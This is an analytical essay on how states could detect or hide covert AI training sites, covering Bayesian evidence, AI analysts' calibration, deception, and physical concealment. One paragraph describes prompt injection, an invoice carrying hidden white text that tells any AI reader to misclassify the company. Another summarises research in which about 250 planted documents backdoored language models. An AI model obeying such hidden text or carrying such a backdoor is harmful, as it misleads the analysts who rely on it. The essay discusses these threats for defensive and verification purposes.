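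Current lie detection methods are far from good enough. The polygraph records signs of stress such as pulse, breathing and sweating. The World Economic Forum (2016) reported that estimates of its accuracy ranged from chance to 100%, while brain scans had reached up to 90% in laboratory studies. Volunteers in laboratory studies usually lie because an experimenter asked them to, which is different from hiding a state secret. Pravytskyi, Merzlykin and Stepanyuk (2024) cite deep-learning systems that were 57 to 63% accurate, little better than chance. Agencies use polygraphs anyway, and MIT Technology Review puts the number of screenings at more than 2.5 million a year.

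In 2003 the US National Research Council illustrated the problem with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the council thought likely in practice. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent employees would also fail. If they set it to fail only about 40 people, eight of the spies would pass. Scher accepts that polygraphs are unreliable for screening but thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation.

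A much better lie detector would still catch only people who knew about the project. An official who had never heard of the secret site could sincerely deny that it existed, so the state would have reason to offer such officials for interview. If the state had the same detector, it could also test its staff in advance and send only those who passed.

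## Combining weak evidence, and being deceived

A weak lie-detector result, a warm roof and an odd shipment are each poor evidence of a covert project, but together they might be good evidence. Statisticians measure the strength of a piece of evidence by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. If 90% of hidden training sites and 9% of innocent buildings give off constant heat, that heat has a ratio of 10. Evidence that looks suspicious but is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and is worthless.

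To update a suspicion, the analyst multiplies:

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In the illustrative search of 100,000 buildings, a flagged building had odds of 1 to 526 of being a hidden site. Suppose the collector learns that one of these buildings gives off constant heat (a likelihood ratio of 10), draws power that its declared business doesn't explain (8) and receives suspicious shipments (7). These ratios are invented. If the three pieces of evidence are independent, their ratios multiply to 560 and the odds rise to 560 to 526, or a chance of about 52%.

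Counting buildings gives the same answer. The classifier flagged about 1,000 innocent buildings and two hidden sites. We can assume for simplicity that hidden sites always show all three traces, so both stay on the list. One in 10 of the innocent buildings is constantly warm, which leaves about 100. One in eight of those draws unexplained power, which leaves 12 or 13, and one in seven of those receives suspicious shipments, which leaves about two. The collector ends up with roughly four buildings, half of them hidden sites.

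### Two clues with one cause

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if an innocent building with one trace is no more likely than other innocent buildings to have the next, and the same is true among hidden sites. Heat and electricity use may well fail this test. In a cold store, for example, compressors running day and night both give off heat and draw a lot of power. If the power reading only repeats the heat reading, it adds no evidence, and its ratio is 1 instead of 8.

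| Evidence about a flagged building | Combined ratio | Chance that it is a hidden site |
|---|---|---|
| Constant heat, in one image or in ten | 10 | 2% |
| Heat, power and shipments, with power repeating heat | 70 | 12% |
| Heat, power and shipments, all independent | 560 | 52% |

Whether the evidence is independent therefore matters more than how much of it there is. Nine more thermal images would confirm that the building is warm, which the collector already knew, whereas one customs record could raise the chance from 2% to 12%.

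In *Are you secretly training AI?*, a 2024 student project, Cankaya argues that an operator might mask individual signatures, but that the combination of heat, power and network traffic makes large sites detectable. Heat and power overlap, so the combination is weaker evidence than three independent signatures would be. An operator who put the chips inside a working steelworks would also have the same innocent explanation for both. Teague and colleagues argue more cautiously about undersea data centres, concluding that no single kind of sensor rules them out but that layers of detection make evasion much harder. Their layers include watching construction and listening for a running site with underwater microphones, and these are less likely than heat and power measurements to fail for the same reason.

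Analysts can handle the overlap with a Bayesian network, a diagram that records which facts depend on which, so that they don't count a shared cause twice. Bistline, Blum and colleagues used such networks in *A Bayesian Model to Assess the Size of North Korea's Uranium Enrichment* to estimate how much uranium North Korea could enrich. They asked experts to estimate the country's stocks of key centrifuge materials and parts, represented the uncertainty about each stock in the network, and looked for the bottleneck that would limit expansion. Nobody has published an equivalent with measured ratios for covert AI projects. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies can achieve by combining all their methods.

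### The case for a superior analyst

Intelligence agencies usually divide this work among specialists in images, intercepts and finance, who may see one another's conclusions but rarely the raw material. An AI analyst could examine all the raw material together and notice that the heat and power readings share a cause, or that three reports from different agencies all rely on one informant.

AI could also test many explanations for the same building, such as a cold store, a Bitcoin mine, a military bunker and a covert training site. Intelligence analysts call this the analysis of competing hypotheses. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of 988 cases, includes it in a library of 12 analytic techniques that AI models can choose from. *GroundWork* (2026) shows why comparing explanations is useful. In one demonstration, an analyst wrote two opposed judgments about whether a supply gap would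 close within five years, and the software rated each piece of evidence against both. Much of the evidence had a likelihood ratio close to 1 because it described problems that both judgments took for granted. It had therefore seemed to support whichever judgment the reader was considering.

A tireless analyst can also give proper weight to missing evidence, whereas a busy human team might never record that it had looked and found nothing. Suppose 70% of hidden sites and 10% of innocent buildings receive suspicious shipments. Finding such shipments has a likelihood ratio of 7, and a thorough search that finds none has a ratio of 30% divided by 90%, or a third. If the building had the same heat and independent power readings as before but no suspicious shipments, the chance that it is a hidden site would be 5% instead of 52%.

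The largest gain may come from choosing what to collect next. The AI analyst could order thermal images of all 1,000 or so flagged buildings, then check shipping records for the 100 that turn out to be constantly warm. It could request stolen electricity data, the hardest to collect, only for the 16 that remain, where the data could still change the answer.

Testing many explanations, however, produces more false alarms. If an AI analyst checks each building for 20 unrelated oddities, and each occurs in 1% of innocent buildings, then 18% of innocent buildings will have at least one. An analyst who reports the oddity without mentioning the 19 checks that found nothing will make the building look far more suspicious than it is.

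### What processing cannot add

However good the analyst, information theory sets a limit that engineers call the data processing inequality:

Information about the site in the report ≤ information about the site in the data

If the collected data would look the same whether or not a building held a covert project, their likelihood ratio is 1, and sorting, translating or summarising them cannot change that. An AI system that sharpens a blurred satellite image may draw plausible chillers on a roof, but it bases them on images of other roofs, so they are not evidence about this one.

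The limit is less restrictive than it sounds. "Data" here includes everything the analyst knows about physics, construction and the state's past behaviour, and human analysts probably extract only a small part of the information in their archives. The limit also applies only to a fixed set of data, and the AI analyst can request more.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, examines whether AI could infer secrets from information that nobody protects. It distinguishes technological secrets, such as an unpublished algorithm, from social secrets, such as what ministers said in a meeting. A sufficiently capable AI could rediscover a technological secret without spying, because the mathematics is available to everyone. The location of a covert site is closer to a social secret. An AI analyst might predict where a sensible planner would build,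 which would improve the starting odds, but somebody would still have to check whether anything was built there.

### How well AI systems judge

The best public evidence on AI judgement comes from forecasting tournaments, in which entrants give probabilities for future events and organisers score them afterwards. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs. For a yes-or-no question, the AI team's score is:

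100 × ln(AI team's probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for what happened)

The AI team averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, which corresponds to giving the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that its average was −0.26 by summer 2026, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck, though the four best individuals were still human.

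Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, also found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had since won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew the claim he had made a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, though he now works with an AI forecasting company.

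These tournaments probably make the AI analyst look better than it would be at the collector's task. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench includes questions such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, but few of the novel, data-poor problems that governments bring to forecasters. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but a hidden data centre is certainly a data-poor problem. On some ForecastBench questions, entrants also receive the current price from a prediction market, which a collector would not have when judging whether a particular cold store contains chips. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 entrants had done worse than the market price and that none had reliably beaten it.

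Estimating a likelihood ratio also requires conditional judgement, such as how probable a particular shipment would be if the site were covert. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters. Those questions concerned future events, so the weakness may not fully apply to judging evidence about an existing building.

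### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. Calibration matters to a collector because errors in likelihood ratios multiply when the ratios are combined. If an AI analyst reported independent ratios of 10, 8 and 7, but the true ratios were half as large, the combined ratio would be 70 instead of 560, and the chance would be 12% instead of 52%. This is the same loss as from counting the heat twice.

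AI systems' calibration varies widely by subject:

- **Football.** *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found that the probabilities models gave for match results broadly matched how often those results occurred, with no consistent bias.
- **Current events.** *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 prediction-market questions and found all of them overconfident. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average gap of 12 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy.
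- **Science.** In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), the two best models had calibration errors of only 2 to 3 points on multiple-choice questions about mechanisms. When asked whether a scientific advance was feasible, every model was overconfident, with errors of 16 to 31 points.
- **Mathematics.** *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model how likely it was to settle each of 87 open conjectures. It gave itself an average chance of 62% and settled nine, or 10%.

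Football offers thousands of similar past matches to learn from. The worst results came from questions about whether something new could be done, and a search for covert projects is more like those questions because hardly any confirmed cases exist.

Overconfident scores can still be useful for ranking. In the mathematics study, when a conjecture that the model settled is paired with one that it didn't, the model had given the settled one the better chance about 71% of the time. A collector could use scores like that to decide which buildings to photograph first. With a long record of outcomes, it could also correct the scores, by learning that "62%" from this system means about 10%, but it would never learn the outcomes for sites that a state hid successfully.

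Consulting more models is no substitute for that record. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that four leading AI agents made similar predictions across the tournament's 104 matches and couldn't beat the betting market. If four such models all call a building suspicious, their agreement is much closer to one opinion than to four. Adding more models can even make forecasts less accurate. A combined team of all 274 programs in Wilson's tournament scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the best ten.

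The wording of a request may also affect the answer. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes the ability to reach a correct conclusion from the tendency to let evidence alone decide it, and presents evidence that the most capable models' conclusions may shift more than other models' when a question is framed differently. An agency that asks for proof of cheating might therefore get a different answer from one that asks what the building is for. An agency could check for this effect by giving separate copies of the AI analyst opposite instructions and comparing their conclusions.

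### Deception

A covert operator, unlike a football team whose matches are being forecast, would arrange evidence to mislead the collector. Pruet and colleagues write that one of the main unanswered questions for international security is how well AI will draw conclusions from many sources when someone is trying to deceive it.

The Allied deception before the Normandy landings of June 1944 worked largely by making controlled sources look independent. To make Germany expect the main invasion near Calais, Allied planners invented an army group in south-east England. They gave the Germans dummy landing craft to photograph from the air, false radio traffic to intercept, and reports from double agents. One agent, Juan Pujol García, claimed to run 27 sub-agents, none of whom existed. Three days after the landings he told the Germans that Normandy was a diversion, and they kept strong forces near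 Calais for weeks.

All the reports from the 27 sub-agents came from one man working for Britain. A German analyst who treated the sub-agents as independent, and gave each a likelihood ratio of only 2, would have multiplied the odds by about 134 million. An AI analyst might have noticed similarities in the reports' style, but today the deceiver could have another AI write each agent's reports in a different style.

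A covert operator has several ways to do something similar.

**Decoys** increase the number of suspicious buildings. In the search above, about four buildings passed all three tests, and each had a 52% chance of being a hidden site. If the operator added 20 decoys that also passed, that chance would fall to 8%. A convincing decoy is expensive, though. Warm fans might pass the heat test without any computers, but the building would also need a large electricity supply and plausible shipments. An inspector who found a fake data centre would have strong evidence of deception, because an honest state has little reason to build one. The operator would be safer attracting real Bitcoin mines and cold stores to the area.

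**False records** are cheaper to produce. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise* describes nuclear smugglers who set up front companies, forge documents and launder money while trading through ordinary legal channels. The smugglers too often escape detection, but they leave traces in public data. The organisation spent two years working with C4ADS to learn how to search that data.

**Altered images** can mislead software without looking odd to a person. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small, deliberate changes to an image's pixels can make a classifier misidentify it, and patterns painted on real objects can have a similar effect. An intelligence service's own satellite images are hard to tamper with, but images it buys or finds online are less secure. Comparing data from different satellites is a good defence, though models in the *EarthRecord* tests often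 failed to catch altered data that way.

**Text written for a machine** is a newer problem. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it is reading as one stream of text, so it can mistake text in a document for an instruction. An operator could add a line to an invoice, in white type on a white page, telling any AI system that reads it to classify the company as a food distributor. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The collector can reduce the risk by having one model extract only names, dates and amounts, and giving a second model only those. If a human finds the hidden instruction, it is also strong evidence against the company, because a real food distributor would rarely have a reason to include one.

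An operator could also try to corrupt the AI analyst's training by planting documents where developers collect data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a fault that appeared only when a prompt contained a particular phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones had trained on far more text. The fault only made the models write gibberish, and the experiment didn't show that so few documents could make a model overlook a certain kind of building. But it undermines the assumption that a small amount of bad data becomes harmless in a large enough training set.

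### When both sides have strong AI

The operator can have an AI analyst too. Before construction, it could give this analyst simulated images, invoices and power records for the planned site and ask what looks suspicious. It could then change the plan and repeat the test thousands of times. The collector gets no comparable feedback, because nobody tells it which sites it has missed. *Espionage in Our AI Future* suggests that counterintelligence services might also benefit, by adapting crime-prediction tools to predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate.

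The side that plans further ahead may also be able to set traps. Pruet and colleagues describe moves that look attractive until one considers enough of the later steps. For example, an operator might let the collector discover a suspicious warehouse that actually stores frozen fish. The collector demands an inspection, finds nothing else and loses credibility, so its next demand, to inspect the real site, meets more resistance. A collector whose AI considered only the evidence about the warehouse would demand the inspection without foreseeing this.

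The collector also has advantages. The operator can test its plan only against the sensors and sources it knows about, and it can't be sure whether a supplier has talked or a power company's records have leaked. Its cover story has to match each additional independent source. An operator who broke ground in 2027 also has to fool the AI analysts of 2030, which can search the same archived images and customs records as those of 2027. It can improve its future concealment, but it can't change what the old images show. Later analysis helps only if it exposes the project before the forbidden run has done its damage.

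*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* models a similar contest between technologies that help states build nuclear weapons secretly and those that help others detect them. In its simulations, uneven progress between the two makes it harder to predict whether a secret programme would be detected. The paper argues that detection may no longer be enough unless governments also control the technologies that help proliferators. This result partly depends on assuming that AI improves the proliferators' technology smoothly while detection improves in steps. Satellite coverage does improve in steps, with each launch, but analysis software can improve as quickly as the covert operator's software.

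If the two sides' AI systems are about equally good, the advantage probably goes to whichever side controls the records. Better analysis on both sides should therefore favour the collector when a project buys from abroad. A closed state with domestic chips can falsify most of the paperwork and use AI to make the false records consistent. It can also abandon any plan that its own AI detects, so the projects that go ahead will tend to be ones a similar system would miss.

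## Where physical concealment defeats analysis

*Concealment* means removing or disguising a signature so that the collector's sensors record nothing unusual. It leaves an AI analyst with less to examine than deception does, because deception supplies false evidence, such as a forged invoice, a decoy or an invented agent. A small site is not necessarily a concealed one. A site with 100 chips has hardly any signature to remove, and its owner may not be hiding it at all.

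When concealment succeeds, the evidence collected is equally likely whether or not a covert project exists. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and better analysis can't raise it. But operators often move a trace without eliminating it. Chillers hidden under a false roof still have to vent hot air somewhere, and digging a tunnel leaves a heap of rock. Detection then depends largely on whether anyone collects the trace in its new location.

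### How detection fails with size

Koopmanschap and Barten compared sites of four sizes. Of the physical sensors they consider, only satellites need neither access to the country's airspace nor help from its utilities.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Satellites, site not hidden | Satellites, site hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large arrays of towers or chillers | Effective | Partly effective |
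| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Effective | Ineffective |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Ineffective | Ineffective |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary packaged air-conditioning units | Ineffective | Ineffective |

Sharper images would help little with the bottom two rows. A good satellite image shows an air-cooled chiller, but hotels, hospitals and supermarkets have the same chillers. Central chillers serve 3% of American commercial buildings, and packaged units serve 43%. The United States has nearly 6 million commercial buildings, so an AI analyst that never missed a chiller would list about 180,000 addresses, and the list for packaged units would have about 2.5 million. A cluster of 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container, and if they were H100s, it could exceed the strictest draft limit, 10²⁴ operations,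 in about ten months.

Aircraft do slightly better because they can photograph a building from the side and in centimetre detail. Koopmanschap and Barten rate them as partly effective at 1,000 chips, but a state can refuse to let them fly over.

The boundary at 10,000 chips is less certain than it appears in the table, because it rests on one study, Clymer's test of a classifier. The ratings for hidden sites are even less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten call active concealment under-investigated, so "partly effective" is a judgement, not a measured detection rate. They think a site with 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal, but conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. Above 100,000, their main limit on what could be hidden comes from chip counts, which leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

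### Inside a factory

Putting the chips in an ordinary factory leaves most of the signatures in place but gives them an innocent explanation. Teague and colleagues consider this the easiest kind of large site to hide while it is being set up, because lorries already come and go, the staff attract no notice, and there may be little to build. Their main subject is undersea data centres and they didn't study factories in detail, so this too is a judgement, though a plausible one.

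Chips hidden in a factory still have to be cooled, and their cooling equipment can give them away. A furnace sends much of its heat up a chimney at hundreds of degrees, whereas chips warm their coolant to perhaps 50 degrees, and removing heat at such a low temperature takes far more fans and air. An analyst who knows what the factory makes can therefore estimate how much cooling it should need and look for an excess. This is laborious for a person, who would have to learn the layout of every kind of plant, but an AI analyst could do it for every large factory in a country.

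Scher and Thiergart suggest another test, which is to track a building's temperature through the day. A data centre's chips run constantly, so its temperature may stay within a narrow range, whereas a factory that works one shift cools down at night. The test needs several thermal images a day and fails if the factory also works through the night. Scher and Thiergart expect satellites to have trouble telling data centres from other industrial buildings.

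A state can also hide covert training inside a lawful data centre. Extra chips in a back room would add a few per cent to the equipment the state has already declared, and no outside image would distinguish them from the declared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* borrows a remedy from nuclear safeguards called *design information verification*, which requires inspectors to go inside a building and compare it with its plans.

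### Under the ground

Burying a site hides the building but creates two new problems for the operator. The first is the excavated rock. The secret site has about 20,000 square metres of floor, and digging a cavern of that area, 10 metres high, would produce 200,000 cubic metres of rock. That is about half a million tonnes, or 26,000 loads for a 20-tonne lorry. Satellites can photograph the heap, the tunnel mouth and the road between them. From a series of dated images, an AI analyst could estimate how much rock had come out and compare it with how much the stated purpose of the digging would require. A state that reuses an old mine avoids most of this excavation, and Teague and colleagues note that new digging can pass for mining or civil engineering.

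The other problem is heat. Rock conducts heat so poorly that warmth spreads only a few metres into it in a month, so nearly all of the 100 megawatts has to leave through shafts or pipes. Removing it with air that warms by 10 degrees would take more than 8,000 cubic metres of air a second. Water would take only 2.4 cubic metres a second for the same rise, but the site would still have to discharge the warm water somewhere. A thermal satellite could record either outlet if someone pointed it at the right location.

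Analysts can also use seismometers to detect ground vibrations from compressors and fans that cameras can't see. Intelligence services call this *geophysical MASINT* (measurement and signature intelligence). Koopmanschap and Barten describe it as a tool for confirmation only, because the sensors have to be near the suspected site, and add that damping the vibrations could defeat it. Scher and Thiergart would use such methods to detect the construction of underground data centres, but a tunnelling machine sounds much the same when it is digging a railway tunnel.

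Gravity measurements have the same limitation. A cavern contains less mass than the rock it replaced, so gravity above it is slightly weaker. For the cavern just described, at a depth of 100 metres, the difference would be about one part in four million. A good survey instrument can measure changes dozens of times smaller, but only from the ground directly above, and natural variations in the rock can produce differences as large as the cavern's. The satellites that map Earth's gravity can't resolve features much smaller than 100 kilometres across. Even a clear measurement would show only that a cavity existed, not what it was used for.

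Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, is an encouraging precedent for intelligence collectors. The United States, Britain and France exposed it in September 2009, before it began operating. American officials said they had watched the site for several years, but they became confident of its purpose only later, with the help of other intelligence.

### The complex south-west of Beijing

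Outsiders can see the construction of a large Chinese military project but have to infer what it is for, as American officials once did with Fordow. AsiaNews (2025), drawing on a Financial Times report, describes a building site of about 600 hectares some 30 kilometres south-west of Beijing, where the authorities forbid drones and photography. American officials believe it will be a wartime command centre far larger than the Pentagon, and it reportedly includes bunkers to protect Xi Jinping in a nuclear war.

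In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster speculates that the complex could also hide an enormous AI data centre. He points to its size, its security, signs of underground construction and a nearby lake. He acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and describes his review as preliminary and non-specialist.

Most of Webster's points fit a command centre equally well. It too would have tunnels, guards and a ban on photographs, so the likelihood ratio of each is close to 1. The secret site would fill only a three-hundredth of the area, so it would fit there, but it would also fit on many military bases. Webster adds that China would conceal any evidence of a covert programme. If so, finding nothing in the images is only weak evidence against the theory, which becomes very hard to test with overhead imagery.

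Even without knowing what is in the tunnels, analysts would learn more by looking for things that a command centre wouldn't need, such as a 100-megawatt electricity supply with cooling to match. If they found both, the AI theory would deserve serious attention. If they could trace every power line into the complex and the lines' total capacity was far too small for AI training, the theory would be much less plausible unless the site generated its own power.

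### Under water

Webster suggests that the lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat. For calm water, the calculations by Teague and colleagues point the other way. They estimate how much an undersea cluster would warm the water above it:

Temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of the water × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of mixing)

The heat estimates assume that 100,000 H100s and their supporting equipment would draw 150 to 200 megawatts, more than the round figure of 100 used for the secret site. In the sea, a current of 0.17 metres a second would limit the temperature rise to 0.3 °C if 200 megawatts were spread over a width of 100 metres and mixed through 10 metres of water. Most coastal currents are faster than 0.17 metres a second, and temperatures in the calmer oceans already vary naturally by 0.3 to 0.5 °C, so a satellite would probably record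 nothing unusual. A lake is one of the worse places to hide the heat. In still fresh water, a wider cluster releasing 150 megawatts would raise the temperature by about 0.7 °C, or by 2.4 °C in summer, when the warm surface layer doesn't mix with the water below.

Satellites can track warm water if enough of it is at the surface. Researchers tracked the plume from a South Korean nuclear plant of about 5,900 megawatts for up to 100 kilometres, but that plant released its heat at one point on the coast. Sharper thermal cameras may not make weaker plumes detectable. Measuring sea temperature accurately requires comparing two long infrared wavelengths to correct for water vapour, and SatVu's HotSat-2 records a shorter one.

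Sound from an undersea cluster would travel further than its heat. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the power supply. Teague and colleagues estimate the loudness at 127 to 147 decibels on the underwater scale and assume that sound is detectable down to about 75. In shallow water, the loss in decibels is roughly 15 times the logarithm of the distance in metres, which gives a range of 3 to 60 kilometres. After allowing for the seabed, which absorbs more sound over long distances, they estimate a range of 5 to 20 kilometres.

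A state's territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from its coast, so a foreign service would probably have to place its microphones inside them. The American network that listened for Soviet submarines worked over hundreds of kilometres, but it relied on a layer of deep water that carries sound unusually far. Existing undersea data centres lie at about 35 metres or less. A microphone that picked up the hum would also pick up ships' generators, pumping stations and wind farms, and a single offshore turbine can be louder than the whole cluster. Confirming the source would probably mean sending an underwater vehicle to scan the seabed with sonar, which an alert navy could hear.

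Construction is much easier to notice. Perhaps 20 to 30 shipyards in the world could make the pressure vessels. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and fewer can lay the heavy power cables that this site would need. The ships carry transponders that broadcast their position, and if a crew switches one off, a radar satellite can still detect the ship. Following a few dozen ships and shipyards is much easier than searching a coastline's seabed, and an AI analyst could do it continuously. This monitoring would miss the construction if the state had laid the cable before the agreement, or if the work looked like an ordinary commercial project.

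Maintenance would bring ships back to the site. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, faults would interrupt a run on 100,000 chips about every half hour. On land, a technician can often clean a connector or replace a part, but repairing a sealed undersea pod means raising it. Servers in Microsoft's undersea trial failed only an eighth as often as those on land. But that pod drew 240 kilowatts, while a 150-megawatt cluster would draw more than 600 times as much and have thousands of optical links that a drier atmosphere wouldn't protect.

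Teague and colleagues conclude that a determined state could build such a site, but that it would be a much harder way to evade a treaty than a mine or a factory. Their reasoning is convincing as long as large training runs need frequent repairs by hand, but robots or spare capacity could reduce that need.

### Spread over many sites

Dispersing a project hides it by making each part small. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that policymakers often confuse: distributed training, in which a developer links several clusters, and decentralised training, in which many independent contributors pool their computers. A covert project would be distributed, though it could also use methods from decentralised training.

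A covert training run is hard to find when it is split among hundreds or thousands of sites with a handful of chips each. Distance alone doesn't hide a run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but each site would need about 800 megawatts and would be easy to find.

Until recently, slow connections ruled out splitting a training run across distant sites. Chips normally exchange results after every batch of data. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), those exchanges would take 5,000 years for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 at the upload speed of a typical home connection. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many batches, then all the sites average their changes and continue from the result. They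 can also compress what they send. Clark's *Import AI 398* reported in early 2025 that Google DeepMind had cut the necessary bandwidth a hundredfold this way, and warned that this advance undermined policies built on monitoring large data centres.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes the largest run of this kind as of March 2026. Participants, who could join and leave freely over ordinary internet links, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. The model scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 of similar size, which had trained on nearly twice as much text. It did somewhat worse than Llama 2 on several tests of common sense. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the new model was far from the frontier. The run used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly half the strictest draft limit.

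Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had taken a thousandth of the computation of the biggest models. The computation used in internet runs was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, so they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that volunteer networks will gather enough chips this decade, but this obstacle matters less to a state, which can buy them.

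Dispersal would still make a state's training run slower and more expensive. Going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the computation, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as one in a single data centre. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models networks in which every site stays below the strictest proposed reporting limit, 16 H100-equivalents. A run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about three times as much on such a network as in one place. The hardware would cost under $2 million for 10²⁴ operations, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶.

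The last step multiplies the computation by ten and the cost by more than 120. It also takes up to two years, whereas H100s bought with the same money and kept in one building would complete 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks. The resulting model would be only about as good as one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations in an ordinary data centre. Dispersal is therefore a serious threat to a limit of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ operations but a poor way to reach the present frontier. Rahman warns that the figures above 10²⁶ are especially uncertain because they are extrapolated from experiments with at most 16 copies of much smaller models.

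Heat and electricity use would not reveal sites this small, and network traffic would reveal less than it does for a few large sites. Exchanging a trillion-parameter model would produce a three-minute burst of traffic, but the compression that Lidin and colleagues achieved would shorten it to about a second. Rahman thinks monitoring internet traffic would probably be ineffective and puts more trust in chip tracking, whistleblowers, conventional intelligence and tighter limits on unregistered hardware.

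*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) has since proposed one such change, which is to also cap the memory that an unregistered cluster may have. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works and whose staff drafted the treaty with the 16-chip limit. MIRI estimates that the memory cap would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier run and multiply the number of sites by five, to tens of thousands. Technicians would have to visit them all, and MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that such a network could stay secret.

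That confidence depends on the country. If 1,000 technicians maintained the network for two years, the chance of at least one leak would be 55% at the leak rate estimated for Los Alamos and 0.4% at the rate estimated for Biopreparat. The chip accounts are a more reliable defence, because dispersal wastes computation and so requires more chips for the same result.

### Falling computing needs

All these limits describe a fixed number of chips, but better algorithms keep reducing the number that a dangerous project needs. Rahman uses an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year, and assumes that a strict treaty would slow this to 50% a year. The table shows how many H100-equivalents a project would need to match what 100,000 can do when the agreement begins.

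| Years after the agreement | Efficiency triples every year | Efficiency grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 44,000 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 20,000 |
| 6 | 140 | 8,800 |

At the faster rate, the project shrinks from an industrial campus to little more than a container in six years. At the slower rate, it takes almost six years to fall below 10,000 chips, where satellites may fail to detect even an unconcealed site. The faster rate may not apply to a covert project, which would have to discover the new algorithms itself or obtain them from others. Some improvements may also work only in very large training runs.

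A smaller site is harder to detect by every other method as well as by satellite, because it needs less electricity, produces less spoil and employs fewer people. Chip accounting also becomes less useful. A million missing chips are enough for ten projects of 100,000 chips each, but after four years at the faster rate they would be enough for about 800 projects of the same capability. Negotiators can lower the compute threshold to compensate, but each reduction adds more innocent sites to the search.

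Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of an agreement do. Inspectors can track new chips from the factory and monitor declared data centres at any threshold. But chips already hidden when the agreement begins become more useful over time, so it is best to find them early. At the faster rate, 10,000 chips that inspectors missed at the start could do the work of 90,000 two years later.

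## How much analysis can replace inspections

Inspectors inside a factory can see chips that satellites cannot, but someone first has to choose the right factory. Inspections can serve three purposes in an AI agreement: finding hidden sites, establishing what known sites are doing, and assuring other states that nothing else is hidden. Remote analysis can do much of the finding, less of the assuring, and very little of the work of establishing what chips compute.

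### Finding a site

Searching a country by inspection is slow, because each visit covers one building and needs the host's consent. The number of visits depends on the quality of the list of suspects. If each building on the list has a probability p of being a hidden site, then on average:

Visits per hidden site found = 1 ÷ p

The table applies this to the illustrative search of 100,000 buildings, in which the classifier flagged about 1,000. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow set quotas of 10 to 28 inspections a year. The last column assumes 10 inspections a year.

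| Evidence about each building | Chance that it is a hidden site | Visits per find | Time per find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.19% | 527 | 53 years |
| Heat, power and shipments, with power repeating heat | 12% | 8.5 | 10 months |
| Heat, power and shipments, all independent | 52% | 1.9 | 10 weeks |

Better analysis therefore makes a small inspection quota useful well before it can replace inspections. Even with the best evidence in the table, a government that accused the host without a visit would be wrong almost half the time. Raising the chance that the accusation is right from 52% to 99% would take another independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 93, while a single visit would usually settle the question.

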